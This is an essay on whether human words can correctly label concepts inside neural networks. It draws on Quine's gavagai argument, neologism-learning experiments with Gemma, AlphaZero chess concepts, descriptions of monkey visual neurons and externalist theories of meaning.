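The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that even complete evidence about a speaker's behaviour would fit more than one translation. He imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word could also mean "rabbit stage" (a short slice of a rabbit's life) or "undetached rabbit part", two of Quine's alternatives that *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) lists. Whenever one of the three is in view, so are the other two, so more pointing can't show which one the speaker means.

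*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) applies the argument to neural networks. Its example is a classifier that learned to label snow as "wolf" because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. Demichelis doubts that such systems can ever be fully explained, but a photograph of a wolf on grass would expose this mistake. Quine's alternatives are harder to exclude because no photograph can show a rabbit without showing rabbit parts.

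Suppose a network answers questions about pictures, and one of its states is active whenever a picture contains a rabbit. An experimenter can show the network new pictures, or copy that state into the network while it processes a picture without a rabbit.

| Rival to "rabbit" | Experiment | Can it exclude the rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Long ears | Show a donkey, or a rabbit with its ears hidden | Yes |
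| Animal on grass | Show a cow in a field, or a rabbit in a kitchen | Yes |
| Undetached rabbit part | Copy the state in and ask how many there are | Only if we keep the usual translation of "how many" |
| Rabbit stage | Copy the state in and ask whether it is the same one as in an earlier picture | Only if we keep the usual translation of "the same" |

If the network answers "one" in the third experiment, the state seems to stand for a rabbit rather than rabbit parts, since one rabbit has many parts. Quine replied to this kind of evidence that the linguist has to translate the words for counting too. "How many" could mean "how many groups of parts that belong together", and the answer would still be "one". In a network, we could likewise reinterpret the later layers that do the counting. With enough such adjustments, the odd translation fits every intervention as well as the ordinary one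 does.

I don't expect this to trouble an auditor, because two translations that agree on every input and intervention also predict the same network behavior.

 The rivals that matter in practice differ in at least one case that someone can test.

### Giving machine concepts new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should stop relying on existing words. Their premise is that people and machines conceptualise the world differently, so each has some concepts the other lacks. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. If a general pattern led to that move, people have no name for it.

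Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think that even familiar labels can mislead. Their example is the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers found, a single network unit whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. They accept that this isn't a bad label, but they would still write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that the unit probably departs from human sentiment in ways nobody has found yet. The subscript discourages readers from assuming that the two concepts are the same, but it doesn't show where they differ.

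They also propose a way to teach a model new words. The researcher adds a new token, freezes the rest of the model, and trains only the new token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token in the model's input. The training prompts use the new word in ordinary sentences, such as "Give me a ~ answer", and each comes with a preferred response and a rejected one. Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the prompt doesn't contain the word.

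Later studies train the embedding by minimising

*L* = −log σ(β(*g*₁ − *g*₂)) − log σ(β*g*₁)

Here *g*₁ is how much the log probability of the preferred response has risen since training began, and *g*₂ is the same for the rejected response. The first term rewards a growing gap between the two responses, and the second rewards making the preferred one more likely than it was. At the start, *g*₁ and *g*₂ are zero and the loss is 1.39. With β = 0.2, *g*₁ = 10 and *g*₂ = −5, the loss falls to 0.18.

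In one experiment, Google's Gemma model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It chose 5 or 7 so often that 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including a randomly chosen target. A new word trained to mean "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

That word gave the model a human concept. To capture one of the model's own concepts instead, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had Gemma rate its own answers and trained a new word on those it rated highest and lowest. Gemma's average rating was 3.8 out of 5 for answers prompted to be "extremely" the new word and 3.2 for answers prompted to be "extremely not" it. The word evidently captured part of what Gemma rates highly. But it is an input that changes the model's behaviour, so it doesn't show which internal state, if any, represented that concept before the word was trained.

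### When a model defines its new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma what its new words meant. They tested each answer by putting it into the prompt in place of the word. The score is how far the answer moves Gemma from its normal behaviour toward the behaviour in the training examples, as a percentage of the gap between the two. It exceeds 100 percent when Gemma's behaviour goes further than the examples.

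| What the word was trained to produce | New word (%) | Long description (%) | First synonym (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 36 |
| One-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 17 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 13 |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92 | 83 | 25 |

For the long descriptions, Gemma answered twelve questions about each word and a Gemini model condensed the answers into an instruction. Most of these instructions worked well, but a high score doesn't prove that the description matches the concept. The instruction for wrong answers included replying with random strings of characters, which is a different kind of error from giving a plausible false answer.

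Some of the synonyms were strange. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closed 65 percent of the gap to the training examples' average of 1.2. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works for the models but makes little sense to people.

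Other synonyms may come from the way training began. Each new embedding started as a copy of an ordinary word's embedding, either "accurate" or "single". Gemma's synonyms for the short-answer word were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical", and its synonyms for the word that produced "like" were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". We would expect these synonyms if Gemma were defining the starting words. Training the same concept from several starting words would show which synonyms come from the concept rather than the starting word.

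### Teaching chess concepts without naming them

People can also learn a machine's concept without having a word for it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another to help with a task.

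Researchers studying AlphaZero searched for a vector *v* with few large entries by minimising the sum of the absolute values of its entries, subject to constraints based on AlphaZero's positions and the continuations it considered. They kept only vectors that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that helped another AI system learn to choose the right moves.

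Four top grandmasters then tried chess puzzles built from these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried again. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the king's side of the board by capturing with a rook, while AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side. The players' comments suggested they understood such plans.

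This is good evidence that AlphaZero learned some things that experts didn't know but could learn. It is weaker evidence that each vector isolates one concept, because the players might have picked up AlphaZero's general style, which would help with many puzzles at once. It would be useful to check whether they improved more on the concepts they had studied than on others from the same program.

### Are ordinary words enough?

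One objection to inventing words is that people can usually describe an unfamiliar thing by combining words they already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that a description may exist for any concept, but they argue that it could be long and hard to combine with other words, as if we had to define a house every time we mentioned a houseboat. This is an argument about convenience, so it doesn't show that ordinary descriptions must distort a concept.

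*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compares new words with plain instructions in Mistral 7B. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5 percent of the gap and an instruction closed 94.8 percent. For child-friendly answers, the new word closed 69.2 percent and an instruction closed 85.7 percent. Using both new words together closed only 23.4 percent of the gap for child-friendly answers, which suggests that new words may not combine as easily as existing ones.

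But people had already described these concepts, since Park and colleagues used the same instructions to create the training examples. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tried a less familiar concept, answers that are more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer is. The new word produced such answers 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when the prompt contained five examples instead. But they compared the word only with examples, and a good written description might have done better than either.

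Research on animals tests ordinary language more strictly, because nobody chose what the neurons respond to. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in two visual areas of monkeys' brains, using networks trained to predict each neuron's response to a picture. A language model described what the most and least activating pictures had in common, and an image generator drew new pictures from the description. In one of these areas, V4, the new pictures pushed 96.1 percent of neurons above the 95th percentile of their predicted responses to natural images, compared with about 10 percent for random pictures.

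Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked for 97.6 percent of neurons in V4 but only 56 percent in V1, an earlier area that responds to simpler features such as edges. Lad and colleagues suggest that some V1 features may be too fine to describe in words. A description could pass this test and still be too narrow, as "Monday" would be for a feature that responds to every day of the week.

### Will the concepts converge?

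Another view is that the problem will disappear as models get larger and train on more data, because they will come to share our concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that models still fail when inputs are changed in ways too small for people to notice, and that superhuman systems will probably have more unfamiliar concepts. Neither point settles the matter, since a system could share all our concepts and also have others.

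The evidence for convergence is mixed. Lad and colleagues found partly similar arrangements of pictures in neural activity, image models and language models. They also cite work suggesting that different models are more alike in which items they place close together than in their overall arrangement. Two models might both place "dog" near "wolf" but differ in how far they place either from "robot". Nearby words would then indicate a concept's typical examples reasonably well but its boundaries poorly.

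Models can also agree with each other about a word without agreeing with people. The word "lack" shortened the answers of both Gemma and Gemini, two Google models, although no person would take it as a request to be brief.

### Content from outside the network

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) defend a form of externalism, the view that what a state means depends on its relations to things outside the system. In a standard example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a person can't tell elms from beeches, but their word "elm" still refers to elms because of its connections to the trees and to other speakers.

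Cappelen and Dever imagine a bank's neural network that gives a loan applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her credit. The bank shows her the network's calculations, which don't help. It also explains that the network learned from millions of old cases scored by human assessors, and that the same program could have learned to predict political affiliation from different data. On an externalist view, that training history is part of why 550 is a credit score.

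If externalists are right, a human word can be correct for a model's state even if the state's internal details look nothing like ours. Research on activations alone can't establish that the word is correct. In the Othello network, for example, probes and edits show that some states behave like a record of discs on a board. An externalist would add that these states are about Othello because the training sequences came from Othello games. On their view, the relevant evidence is in the training data and in how people use the output.

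However, outside relations don't remove every ambiguity. The classifier's training history connected the label "wolf" with both wolves and snow. The bank's network learned from the assessors' scores, so its output could stand for an applicant's ability to repay or for the score an assessor would have given. The researcher still needs cases where the two possibilities differ.

### Testing a label against its rivals

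A researcher can write down several rival sets of labels before training any probe, then train the same kind of probe on each. For Othello, the labels might be the disc's colour, whether it currently belongs to the player who moves next, and which player placed it. Each set needs its own baseline, because some labels are easier to predict from the input than others.

Garg's analysis of place names shows why. Earlier researchers had trained probes to predict the coordinates of places in New York City from Llama 2's activations. The probes explained 22 percent of the variation in the coordinates for the smaller model and 36 percent for the larger one. Many of the place names mention a borough or contain a number, and Garg explained 33 percent of the variation using only short sequences of letters from the names. From these scores, we can't tell whether the probes detected a place's location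 in the city or the borough mentioned in its name. For places around the world, the probes clearly outperformed the letter sequences. Even then, the labels that score best are only the best of those researchers have tried, as the black-and-white probes demonstrated.

If the description is written in sentences, the researcher can have labelers write it in several languages, each starting from the same activating texts. Translating a finished English description isn't enough, because the translation keeps the English categories. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim mention the Dutch word "gezelligheid", which combines cosiness with the warmth of company. Suppose an English labeler writes "cosiness" for a feature and a Dutch one writes "gezelligheid". To help decide between the two, the researcher could check whether the feature activates on texts about a person alone under a blanket, who is cosy but has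 no company. If all the labelers agree, the category is less likely to come from one language, although if a single model wrote every description, they could agree because of that model's habits.

The most informative cases are those where one near-synonym applies and the other doesn't. Rane and colleagues describe young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and then say that the tall glass contains more. If the glasses were identical, a child who means "higher" by "more" would give the same answers as an adult, no matter how many trials were run. A single trial with glasses of different widths is enough to distinguish the two meanings.

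The same approach works for internal states. "Mine" and "placed by me" agree for every Othello disc that nobody has flipped, so the researcher should choose discs that have changed owner and record what each label predicts before reading the activations. For the bank's network, the useful cases are applicants the old assessors rejected who later repaid loans elsewhere. If the network gives them low scores, "what an assessor would have said" describes its output better than "ability to repay".
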